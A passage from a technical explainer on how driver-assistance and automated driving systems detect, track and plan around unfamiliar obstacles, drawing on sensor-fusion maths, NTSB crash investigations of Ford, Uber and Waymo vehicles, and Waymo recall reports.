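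Supporters of lidar can reply that it measures distance, so the system does not have to learn to estimate it. Lidar records points from a van on its side at night and against a bright sky, whether or not the training data included anything like it. The OccOoD results support their concern about cameras, because the network filled in ordinary scenes only roughly and ranked real unfamiliar objects poorly. But lidar measures nothing in the gaps between its pulses, and the software can discard points it records.

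A crash on 13 June 2026 shows how hard this is to settle from news reports. A Xiaomi SU7 on lane-centring assistance came round a bend and drove into a large mound of earth without slowing. MGR Online's *Xiaomi SU7 พุ่งเหินที่เนินดินจนลอยกลางอากาศ ขณะเปิดระบบช่วยขับ* reports that automatic emergency braking did not activate and that the driver noticed the mound too late. The police said the road had not officially opened. The car was an entry-level 2024 version with 11 cameras, one radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar.

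MGR Online writes that a version of the car with lidar might have detected the mound, but that nobody has confirmed this. 24tv.ua's *Xiaomi SU7 перелетел через земляную насыпь из-за сбоя в системе безопасности* cites unnamed specialists who consider detection highly probable. Both articles draw on the same CarNewsChina report, so they are not independent evidence. The car took off over the mound, which suggests the mound had a sloping face. Software that allows for hills might have treated part of that slope as road.

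Even a side-by-side test of the two 2024 versions would not isolate the effect of the lidar, because the more expensive one also had about six times the computing power, 508 trillion operations a second compared with 84. According to 24tv.ua, the 2026 SU7 has lidar as standard, along with a newer processor. Xiaomi evidently considers the sensor worth its cost, but the Zeekr hit the pole despite having five lidars.

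A fair comparison would test the same car on the same obstacles with and without lidar, using software trained for each setup. The research results come closest, since OccOoD and *ReinSeg* were both tested on objects from STU. But OccOoD scored voxels and allowed errors of up to 1.2 metres, while *ReinSeg* scored individual lidar points. Both tests also used lidar to determine the correct answers, which probably favours the method that takes lidar as input.

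## How sensors must agree before an object counts as real

A car usually doesn't brake on a lidar measurement alone, even if the lidar records hundreds of points on an overturned van. Fusion software first compares the measurement with data from the other sensors, and tracking software looks for the object again in later frames. An object that fails either check may never reach the stages that decide whether to brake.

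### From separate detections to a track

Tracking software keeps an estimate of each object's position and speed, called a track. It predicts where each object will be and matches new measurements to those predictions. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) uses a common method that takes the measurement nearest to the prediction, but only if that measurement falls within a set limit, called a gate.

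Matching a radar echo to a camera box takes an extra step, because the echo has a position on the road and the box has a position in the image. The software converts one to the other with

u = f × X / Z

where X is the object's distance to the side, Z its distance ahead, f the focal length in pixels and u the number of pixels from the centre of the image. If the radar's angle is wrong by one degree, an object 100 metres away appears 1.7 metres to the side of its true position. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that is 17 pixels, about the width of a car at that distance. An error of two degrees puts the echo in the next lane.

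Once the software has matched two measurements, it can combine them according to how uncertain each one is. Radar is better at measuring distance along the road and a camera at measuring position across it, so *Extraction and Assessment of Naturalistic Human Driving Trajectories* (2020), which used roadside sensors, assigned their uncertainties accordingly. A simple version is a weighted average, where σ is the uncertainty of each measurement:

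x = (x_radar / σ_radar² + x_camera / σ_camera²) / (1 / σ_radar² + 1 / σ_camera²)

Suppose the radar places an object 1 metre left of the lane's centre, give or take 1.5 metres, and the camera places it 0.2 metres left, give or take 0.3. The combined estimate is 0.23 metres left, close to the camera's. For distance ahead, the combined estimate would similarly be close to the radar's.

*Deep Learning-Based Robust Multi-Object Tracking via Fusion of mmWave Radar and Camera* (2024) describes a tracker that continues a track along its predicted path when no new measurement matches it, and starts a new track when a measurement doesn't match any existing track.

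A new track is usually tentative. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) confirms a track once it has enough measurements within a set number of recent cycles, and passes on only confirmed tracks. Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, require three consecutive radar updates, which they say removes the vast majority of ghost echoes.

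The table compares two such rules, assuming ten frames a second, a car travelling at 106 km/h and an independent chance of a match in each frame.

| Chance of a match per frame | Three matches in three frames | At least three in five | Average distance driven before three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.9% | 99.1% | 11 m |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 41 m |
| 30% | 2.7% | 16.3% | about 150 m |
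| 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.3 km |

If the last row is random noise, either rule removes nearly all of it. But an obstacle that the sensors detect in only 30% of frames may not get a confirmed track before the car hits it. Cameras make this worse because a camera that misses an object in one image tends to miss it in the next. Neither rule removes a bridge, which can return an echo in every frame.

Software also needs a rule for deleting tracks. The tracker in the roadside study deletes a track after more than 50 missed radar frames, or about five seconds. The 2024 radar-camera tracker does so after 20 frames without a detection, or sooner if the object has been visible too inconsistently. At 106 km/h, a car covers 147 metres in five seconds, so a false track kept that long could cause braking well after the original error. Deleting tracks quickly avoids this, but an object the sensors detect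 only now and then keeps returning to tentative status. This may have happened in Delray Beach, where, according to Tesla, its vision system had not consistently tracked the lorry.

### What agreement gains and loses

Requiring radar and camera to agree removes many false objects. If their errors are independent, the chance that both report an object is the product of their separate chances:

P_both = P_radar × P_camera

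The figures below are invented to show the effect. In this example, the radar keeps stationary echoes, and the camera recognises ordinary cars far more reliably than vans on their sides. The 30% for the van is close to what an ordinary detector achieved on unfamiliar objects in two of the tests by Ilyas and colleagues.

| | Radar alone | Camera alone | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
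| False objects on 1,000 empty stretches of road | 100 | 20 | 2 | 118 |
| Ordinary cars detected | 95% | 98% | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| Vans on their sides detected | 95% | 30% | 28.5% | 96.5% |

For ordinary cars, requiring both sensors to agree seems worthwhile because it removes 98% of the radar's false objects and lowers detection by only about two percentage points. For the van, it lowers detection from the radar's 95% to 28.5%. Even a perfect radar would raise this only to 30%, because the product of the two sensors' detection chances can't exceed the smaller one.

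Requiring two sensors to agree prevents fewer false alarms if both tend to fail in the same place, as may have happened when the Li L9 stopped for a billboard.

Some trackers calculate the probability that an object exists instead of applying a strict rule. For each sensor, they multiply the odds by the probability of its result if an object is there, divided by the probability of that result if nothing is there. Starting from even odds, or a 50% probability, the radar detection in the example multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. If the camera detects nothing, software tuned to ordinary cars multiplies them by 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.02. The probability that an object exists is then 16%, below the initial 50%.

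That correction is wrong for a van on its side. The camera misses 70% of such vans, so the second factor should be 0.70 / 0.98, or 0.71, and the probability should be 87%. A missing camera detection is strong evidence against an ordinary car but weak evidence against an unfamiliar object. The software can't easily allow for this because it hasn't yet determined which of the two might be ahead.

Research systems differ in how much agreement they require. *Multi-Object Tracking with Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2024) starts tracking an object only when the camera and lidar both detect it, and discards new detections that come from only one sensor. Such a system never tracks a van that its camera fails to detect, however many lidar points the van returns.

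*Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) instead continues tracking if either sensor fails. Its tracker missed only about 0.25 to 0.30% of objects, but its false-positive rate was above 4%, and in one case a spurious radar return appeared as a person in the combined output. These rates don't measure how early a track became available. The survey *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking* (2024) criticizes common detection scores for ignoring an object's speed and distance, both of which matter for braking.

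### Checking for an object without naming it

Requiring camera confirmation is a serious problem for unfamiliar objects because the camera system usually has to recognise an object to confirm it. Akula and colleagues tested a less demanding check on a golf cart. Once the radar has confirmed a track, their software marks the corresponding area of the camera image and counts the pixels that lie on an edge, meaning a sharp change in brightness. If these make up at least 2.5% of the area, the software treats the object as real. The check doesn't use object classes, so an overturned van could pass as easily as an upright one.

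On 317 labelled images, the check accepted 158 of 159 obstacles, but also 80 of 158 areas without one. Raising the threshold to 8% reduced false acceptances to 24 but increased missed obstacles from 1 to 29. In the evening, street lighting and reflections added edges, and only 27% of the accepted areas contained an obstacle.

In 33 staged runs at 20 to 30 km/h, the cart braked every time for an obstacle, including a cardboard box. It also braked in all three runs where the objects were near its path but not in it. Akula and colleagues expect a higher threshold to reduce such false braking, but this may not help much, because the objects and their edges were real. A more likely cause seems to be that their published braking condition doesn't include how far to the side the object is.

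The cart ignored anything more than 25 metres away, about half the distance a car needs to stop from 106 km/h. A corrugated metal sheet in the paper's sample images had edges in only 0.3% of its area and failed the check, so smooth surfaces such as the plain side of a trailer might fail too. The experiment shows that a camera can help confirm an obstacle without recognising it, but not that this would work at motorway speeds without frequent false braking.

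### San Antonio, February 2024

In the two Ford crashes covered by the NTSB's 2026 investigation, the combined data never reached the confidence that AEB requires. Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system. They were travelling faster than 65 mph, so ACC would not have slowed them for a stationary vehicle.

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, the first car, a Ford, hit a Honda CR-V standing in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), and neither the driver nor the system braked. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and at that speed the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds.

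Another driver had swerved around the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, by her estimate. The NTSB concluded that the Ford was not directly behind her and that this was not a cut-out, in which a lead vehicle changes lanes and reveals a stopped one. The investigators could not establish what the radar and camera had detected because the Ford's main assistance module saved no data about the crash.

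### Philadelphia, March 2024

The second crash is better documented. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Hyundai Elantra was stopped behind a Toyota Prius in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. According to the police, the Prius had broken down and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. The road was dark and in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died, one while standing beside the Elantra and the other while getting out of it.

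Shortly before, a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars and crashed into the barriers further on. The Ford's module saved these readings of the combined radar and camera data:

| Time before impact | Vehicle in the combined data | Distance ahead | Confidence (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | Moving, 4.65 m to the right | 71 m | 0 |
| 1.8 s | Moving, 5.05 m to the right | 71 m | 0 |
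| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None | – | 0 |
| 0.4 s | Stationary, 0.45 m to the left | 15 m | 0 |
| 0.2 s | Stationary, 0.75 m to the left | 8 m | 0 |

The NTSB says the moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, which had reached the centre lane just beyond the Elantra. At 1.8 seconds, the Ford was about 57 metres from the Elantra, roughly the last point where full braking could have stopped it in time. The data then showed no vehicle for six readings in a row, while the Ford closed from about 51 to 19 metres from the Elantra.

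The Elantra was visible to the camera during this gap. An image from one second before impact shows it about 30 metres ahead, with what appears to be a person beside it. Its rear lights were either on or reflecting the Ford's headlights. Yet the camera system never recorded a threat or reported a blockage. The failure therefore seems to have occurred in image processing, although the stored copy is too small to show how clear the original was.

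The NTSB thinks the radar alone had probably detected the Elantra when it finally appeared in the combined data. AEB needs a confidence of 5, and the system never requested braking. The investigators suggest that AEB may not have accepted a radar signal alone as enough, because false alarms are more serious for AEB than for FCW. The system requested an FCW alert in the last 0.2 seconds, but the record doesn't show whether the driver received it.

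Under the NTSB's braking assumptions, automatic emergency braking triggered 0.4 seconds before impact would have reduced the speed by only about 4 mph, so more confidence at that point would have made little difference. The more serious failure was the missing detection in the preceding 1.5 seconds.

The meaning of zero confidence is somewhat uncertain, because the Genesis also had a confidence of zero even though its recorded position matches the physical evidence. The number may partly reflect the system's assessment of whether a vehicle was a threat, not only whether it was real. The Genesis may also have hidden the Elantra for part of the approach. With only two seconds of data, the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes or whether this was a cut-out.

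### Ford's explanation and the NTSB's findings

Ford told investigators that it did not expect current AEB systems that combine radar and camera data to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in such conditions. It cited the limits of the industry's sensors, along with high speed, darkness and the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles. The owner's manual, however, lists detection of moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed, though it warns that detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night.

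The NTSB largely accepted Ford's technical assessment. It found that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of the cars' forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, although a new federal standard covers such conditions. It also found that in Philadelphia, the systems would have been more likely to warn earlier or reduce the crash's severity if the car had been travelling at the 45 mph limit. Even if the Elantra had appeared only 15 metres ahead, immediate full braking from 45 mph would have reduced the impact speed to about 31 mph.

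The investigators concluded that both drivers had enough opportunity to react. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds and at the car's central screen for the other four. In Philadelphia, the NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the state's legal limit of 0.08. She was also probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel.

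The NTSB found that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond. For the San Antonio crash, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. For the Philadelphia crash, it listed excessive speed and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise, but not the failure to detect the Elantra. This is a little surprising, since only the Philadelphia record includes what the sensors detected.

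Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford told NHTSA its safeguards had worked as designed and that inattention or misuse caused most incidents. This is compatible with the crash data. AEB was designed not to brake at such low confidence, so a system can work as designed and still not brake for a car in its lane.

In The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, Ford says its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and cites more than half a billion miles of use. That mileage can't establish the safety claim without a comparable crash rate for unassisted driving. The NTSB cites an IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars in which Level 2 systems did not lower crash rates compared with crash-avoidance features alone.

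The NTSB recommended that Ford keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is in use. This would close an obvious gap, but it would not have prevented either crash, because AEB was already on in both cars.

### Ordinary cars and unfamiliar objects

The Honda and the Elantra were ordinary cars, upright and with their rears towards the Ford. Few objects should be easier for a driving camera to recognize, yet the system did not brake. The record of the Philadelphia crash shows directly that the system can assign a car zero confidence until impact.

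An overturned van or a hanging pole can be expected to be no easier to detect under the same rule and in similar conditions. This is an inference, because neither crash involved such an object. Darkness and high speed probably hindered detection regardless of vehicle type, and a large van in daylight might be easier to detect than the Elantra was at night. But if AEB needs confirmation from a camera that relies on familiar shapes, the unfamiliar shape of a van on its side would be a disadvantage that the Elantra did not have.

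## How an object of unknown class is treated in prediction and path planning

In Philadelphia, the Ford's combined data contained no vehicle for most of the last two seconds. If sensor fusion instead passes on a solid object in the lane, with a confirmed track but no class, the software has a position, a rough size and perhaps a speed. It must still predict where the object will be when the car arrives, and choose a path and a speed. Much of that work normally relies on the class.

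Makers of driver-assistance systems publish very little about this step. The best public records come from Uber and Waymo, which built automated driving systems meant to do all the driving on their routes. Uber's was a prototype with an employee at the wheel to intervene, while Waymo's robotaxis can carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. A driver-assistance system usually has a simpler planner and can leave a difficult object to the driver, so these records are only a guide to what cars on sale may do.

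### What the planner gets from a class

The class supplies a motion model, which is a rule for how the object is likely to move. Without one, the simplest prediction is that the object keeps its present velocity v, so that after a time T its position x becomes

x(T) = x + v × T

A class improves on this. A car will probably follow its lane, for example, whereas a pedestrian may stop or turn round.

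The class also sets the safety margin. A planner might leave 1.5 metres beside a cyclist, who can wobble, but only half a metre beside a traffic barrel. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side. It can pass a barrel at the edge of the lane without moving over, but it would have to move over to pass a cyclist there.

Finally, the class helps the software estimate how much harm a collision would do. Many planners give each possible path a cost and choose the cheapest. In simplified form, the cost is

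J = J_path + Σ P_i × D_i

where J_path covers lost time, discomfort and leaving the lane, P_i is the probability of hitting object i on that path, and D_i is the damage from hitting it. If D_i is far too low, the car may drive into an object that its sensors have located perfectly.

A system can use the wrong motion model even when it has classified an object correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted, covers 444 vehicles and two collisions with the same pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. Waymo's software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly, and a robotaxi hit it. Several minutes later, a second Waymo vehicle did the same. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

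### Choices when the class is missing

A planner can be designed to ignore objects that the system can't classify. This keeps the car from braking for steam, spray and sensor errors, but it also means the car may hit a real obstacle that the system can't classify.

The software can also treat the object as static, which is correct for an overturned van, a concrete barrier or a pole that hangs still. It then only has to check whether the object overlaps the car's path. A small error in position can make it place a narrow obstacle outside that path. Before the Tempe crash described below, one of Uber's test vehicles hit a bent bollard that stuck out from a bicycle lane into part of the vehicle's lane. The static assumption fails for anything that is already moving or starts to move.

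A more cautious planner can assume the worst plausible class. If an unidentified object might be a person able to run at 3 metres per second, it could move up to 9 metres, more than two motorway lanes, before a car three seconds away arrives. The car would therefore have to slow for every bin bag on the hard shoulder. The worst class for predicting movement may also be the wrong one for emergency braking. On a car like the Mach-E, treating the object as a person could keep AEB from acting at motorway speed.

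A car can slow down and wait for better data instead of guessing, but it needs a long distance to do so. Slowing gently from 106 to 80 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 93 metres. The car then needs about 30 metres to stop with full braking, so it must begin slowing more than 120 metres from the obstacle. Drivers behind may not expect a car to slow on an apparently clear road.

The software also needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11467*, a copy of a crash report made to NHTSA, describes a Waymo vehicle that stopped for a closed barrier arm at a Los Angeles car park in July 2025, then moved forward slowly and hit it. The vehicle had evidently detected the arm, since it had stopped for it. A driver-assistance system can alert the driver instead of deciding for itself, which works if the driver is paying attention.

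### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing from left to right, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the SUV had approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest public account of how a planner handled an object it could not classify. Uber's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane, and predicted its path from that goal and its earlier positions.

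When the class changed, however, the software no longer used the object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. The planner treated such an object as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the SUV's path. The table shows what followed.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | In the SUV's path? |
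|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Static | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the lane to the left | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Static | Partly |
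| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Fully |

Judging by its recorded speeds, the SUV was about 110 metres from the point of impact at the first detection, far more than it needed to stop.

The lost history mattered because software needs at least two positions, x₁ and x₂, to calculate a velocity:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / Δt

After each change of class, the software used only the pedestrian's newest position, so it had no velocity for her. After every change except the last, it predicted that she would stay where she was. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers nearly 6 metres between the first detection and the moment 1.5 seconds before impact. That is more than the width of a lane on this road, yet the software never predicted that she would cross the lane.

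Keeping the history might not have been enough, because the wrong class sometimes did as much damage as the missing one. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the class had lasted long enough for the software to use some earlier positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or a bicycle there normally would.

The NTSB writes that the system never classed her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design did not account for jaywalkers. But the agency also writes in the same report that the software could predict such a crossing for someone it continually classed as a pedestrian. The design therefore seems to have made some provision for jaywalkers, but only if the system classed them as pedestrians, which it never did with her. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from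 crosswalks.

At 1.5 seconds, the software again classed her as "other" and planned to steer around her to the right. That would have been sensible for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right, so the plan took the SUV towards where she was heading. At 1.2 seconds, the software located her fully in the SUV's lane, and steering around her was no longer possible.

### One second without braking

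Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the suppression began. Uber told the investigators that it wanted to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres.

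The suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. When it ended, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the crash, and the designers had not allowed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Instead, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

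When the suppression began, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact, and it covered about 19 of them during that second. Even without the suppression, the SUV would have hit at more than 30 mph under Uber's braking limits, because the limit on changes in deceleration made the braking force build up slowly. To stop from 45 mph under the same limits, the SUV needed about 42 metres. It therefore had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software was still predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane. Because of this error, the SUV was already too close to stop when the suppression began, although the suppression made the crash worse.

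The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking (AEB), which Uber's system switched off while driving the car. Volvo simulated how this AEB would have responded to 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. It activated 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, prevented the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, since the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The SUV was also travelling at about 43 mph when AEB would have activated, which is the limit the NTSB gives for that car's pedestrian function.

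After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the limit on changes in deceleration from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With the higher limit, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. Uber reported no rise in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

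In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. It also correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, so the simulation doesn't show how well the new prediction rules would work for an object the software couldn't classify.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, and it criticised Uber's safety culture. If the object had been an overturned van already lying in the lane, the assumption that it was static would have been right, and the planner would have counted it as an obstacle. The Tempe crash is therefore stronger evidence about unknown objects that move than about the obstacles in most of the Chinese crashes. A one-second delay would be harmful in either case, since a car at 106 km/h travels 29 metres in a second.

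### Waymo and the utility pole

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo vehicle pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was injured, but Waymo recalled 672 vehicles because of this one collision. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed the conditions that had to coincide for such a crash. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road and in the vehicle's intended path. The map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and nothing else nearby would have made the vehicle steer away. The perception system had also given the pole a low "damage score".

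Waymo did not define this score in the filing or give the pole's class. The name suggests an estimate of the harm in hitting the object, like D in the formula above. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a path through the pole has a damage cost of 0.1 and that a path around it costs an extra 0.5 in time and awkward steering. The planner would choose the path through the pole, but with a damage cost of 100 it would go around. A low damage cost can therefore lead a vehicle to drive into a pole that it has detected and located correctly.

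Waymo told The Robot Report that the software update corrected the error in the damage score. Waymo also added hard road edges to its maps near poles, and every affected vehicle had both changes by 6 June 2024. The planner can use these edges to avoid a pole even if the score is wrong again. They work only for permanent objects, so they would not help with a van that had just overturned.

The planner also has to weigh hazards in proportion to one another, because overestimating one danger may lead it to steer the vehicle into another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymo vehicles that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones. It gives two causes, a failure to recognise the zone and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

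### Gates and chains

Waymo's 2025 recall involved more collisions, but the recall report gives less detail about their cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles that had collided, or might collide, with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more between February and December 2024. None of these collisions caused an injury.

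Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected the objects or responded to them. It did not say how many collisions had each cause or what assumptions about the objects its planner used. A chain across a driveway is thin enough to return few lidar points, so sensing may have been the problem in some cases. A gate is much larger, and it blocks the path only when closed, although its class stays the same.

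Waymo released a software remedy on 7 November 2024, and the whole fleet had it by 26 December. Waymo wrote that it "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, but gave no collision rates from before or after the change. The last of the nine additional collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout. The collision with the barrier arm in Los Angeles happened seven months later, so the problem remained, although one collision isn't enough to tell whether it had become rarer.

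NHTSA had also been investigating these collisions as part of a wider inquiry. In its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), the agency wrote that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", and asked how Waymo's system handled normally stationary objects that it detects as moving, such as cargo on a trailer. According to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, the final count was 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, and NHTSA took no further action. Those totals include traffic violations and other unexpected behaviour, so they are not a count of collisions with unfamiliar objects.

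### Deciding what a car can drive over

Braking hard for a plastic bag blowing across a motorway may be more dangerous than hitting it, so a planner has to judge whether the car can safely drive over or through an object. Knowing the object's class helps but is not enough, because an empty cardboard box and one full of tiles look the same and have the same class, but only the empty one is safe to hit.

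Software can also use physical evidence to distinguish a bag, which flutters in the wind and returns little radar signal, from a concrete block, which stays still and keeps its shape. But an empty plastic barrier may also return a weak radar echo. Height is useful because a car with 17 centimetres of ground clearance can pass over a 12-centimetre object between its wheels. Hard braking, however, lowers the front of the car and may close the gap.

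Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9517* describes a December 2024 collision in Culver City, in which a Waymo vehicle travelling at 15 mph hit a small piece of debris in its lane. The debris became lodged in a front wheel well. Such a collision could happen because the system failed to detect the debris or because it decided the debris was safe to drive over.

A vehicle can recognise something without knowing whether to drive through it, and flood water is the clearest example. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but drove on into an impassable flooded section. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the interim remedy restricted where and when the vehicles could drive if flooding was likely, but did not improve their judgement of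 whether water was passable. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

This problem is even harder for driver-assistance systems, because a maker cannot keep its customers off every road that might have a difficult object on it. The maker can rely on the driver to steer around debris, but only if the driver notices it.

### Planning without a list of objects

An end-to-end driving network turns camera images, and sometimes other sensor data, directly into a path. In the simplest form of training, the program compares the planned position p at each moment t with the position p* that a human driver reached, and minimises the error:

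L = Σ |p_t − p*_t|²

This formula doesn't require a class. If the training data contain drivers steering around an overturned van, the network can learn to do the same without a label for the van. Some designs still train the network to report objects or occupied space because this helps it learn. A maker may also keep a separate AEB function that uses classes.

Vision-language-action models, which carmakers promoted heavily in 2025 and 2026, start from a network trained on large collections of images and text. Further training on driving data enables the network to output a path, often with a description of the scene. The model does not have to classify an object, and if it does, it can use any phrase, such as "a van on its side". Photographs of overturned vans are common enough online that the model may recognise one even if no car in the maker's fleet has recorded one.

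These are good reasons to expect an improvement, but the network still depends on its training data. In nearly every recording of an open lane, human drivers go straight on. If the underside of a van produces no familiar pattern in the network, the network will most likely output the path it would choose for an empty road. It then misses the obstacle even though no stage has classed it as background.

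Makers claim that the newer systems handle rare situations better, usually citing their own drives and simulations. Average scores are poor evidence for this. If one recording in 10,000 contains an unusual obstacle and a network misses the correct path there by 4 metres, its average error over all the recordings rises by only 0.4 millimetres. Tests on recorded drives also cannot show whether a small early mistake would develop into a collision, because the images follow the human driver's route whatever the network plans.

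Overall safety records have the same limitation. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo claims that its cars outperform comparable human drivers and greatly reduce crashes with injuries. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show how the cars handle rare obstacles or what an end-to-end planner contributes. The same article reports that California had just barred Waymo's vehicles from motorways because they had entered construction zones, so a company can claim a good overall record while its vehicles still fail in unusual scenes.

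Independent research offers some indirect support. As described earlier, Gemini did well on unusual poses, and text-guided detectors did well on small road obstacles. But those tests did not involve planning, and a network that can identify an overturned van may still plan a path through it. Driving the same car at the same unfamiliar obstacles with both kinds of software would provide more direct evidence.

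Crashes would also be harder to investigate. The NTSB could trace the Tempe failure because Uber's software had recorded a class and a predicted path at each step. A network that outputs only a path leaves no such record unless its designers add one. A vision-language-action model may also produce a written explanation, but that explanation is another output of the network and may not match the process that produced the path.

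## How the decision to brake weighs missed obstacles against false stops

A driver-assistance system may register a possible overturned van in the car's lane while the evidence is still weak. If the system waits for more evidence, the car may get too close to stop. If it brakes at once and the van turns out to be a shadow, a lorry behind may hit the car. Manufacturers have to decide in advance how much evidence the system needs before it brakes, and Ford has cited the danger of false stops as a reason for requiring a lot.

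### How early the system must decide

The time to collision (TTC) shows how long the system has, but not how hard the car must brake. The required deceleration a shows that. For a stationary obstacle at distance d and a car travelling at speed v, it is the constant braking that would stop the car exactly at the obstacle:

a = v² / 2d

Because d equals v × TTC, this is the same as v / (2 × TTC). An obstacle three seconds away therefore requires twice the deceleration at 120 km/h as at 60 km/h. The table assumes the brakes can slow the car at 8 metres per second squared, a little less than the 1 g in the NTSB's calculations.

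| Distance | TTC at 120 km/h | Braking needed (m/s²) | TTC at 60 km/h | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3.0 s | 5.6 | 6.0 s | 1.4 |
| 69.4 m | 2.1 s | 8.0 | 4.2 s | 2.0 |
| 50 m | 1.5 s | 11.1 (impossible) | 3.0 s | 2.8 |
| 17.4 m | 0.5 s | 32 (impossible) | 1.0 s | 8.0 |

At 60 km/h, the car can still stop if it starts braking about 17 metres, or 1.0 second, from the van. At 120 km/h it must start about 69 metres, or 2.1 seconds, away, so the system has to decide using much poorer sensor data. At 69 metres the van covers a sixteenth as many pixels as at 17, and its radar echo is about 250 times weaker. A one-degree error in the radar's angle measurement shifts the van's estimated position sideways by 1.2 metres instead of 0.3.

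The system can use any spare time before it must brake to collect more evidence. If it detects the van 100 metres ahead at 120 km/h, it can wait 0.9 seconds and still stop in time. If full braking starts 0.1 seconds too late, the car hits the van at 26 km/h, and a delay of 0.5 seconds raises the impact speed to 59 km/h.

Steering makes early braking harder to justify. To move y metres sideways at a sideways acceleration s, a car needs roughly

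t = √(2y / s)

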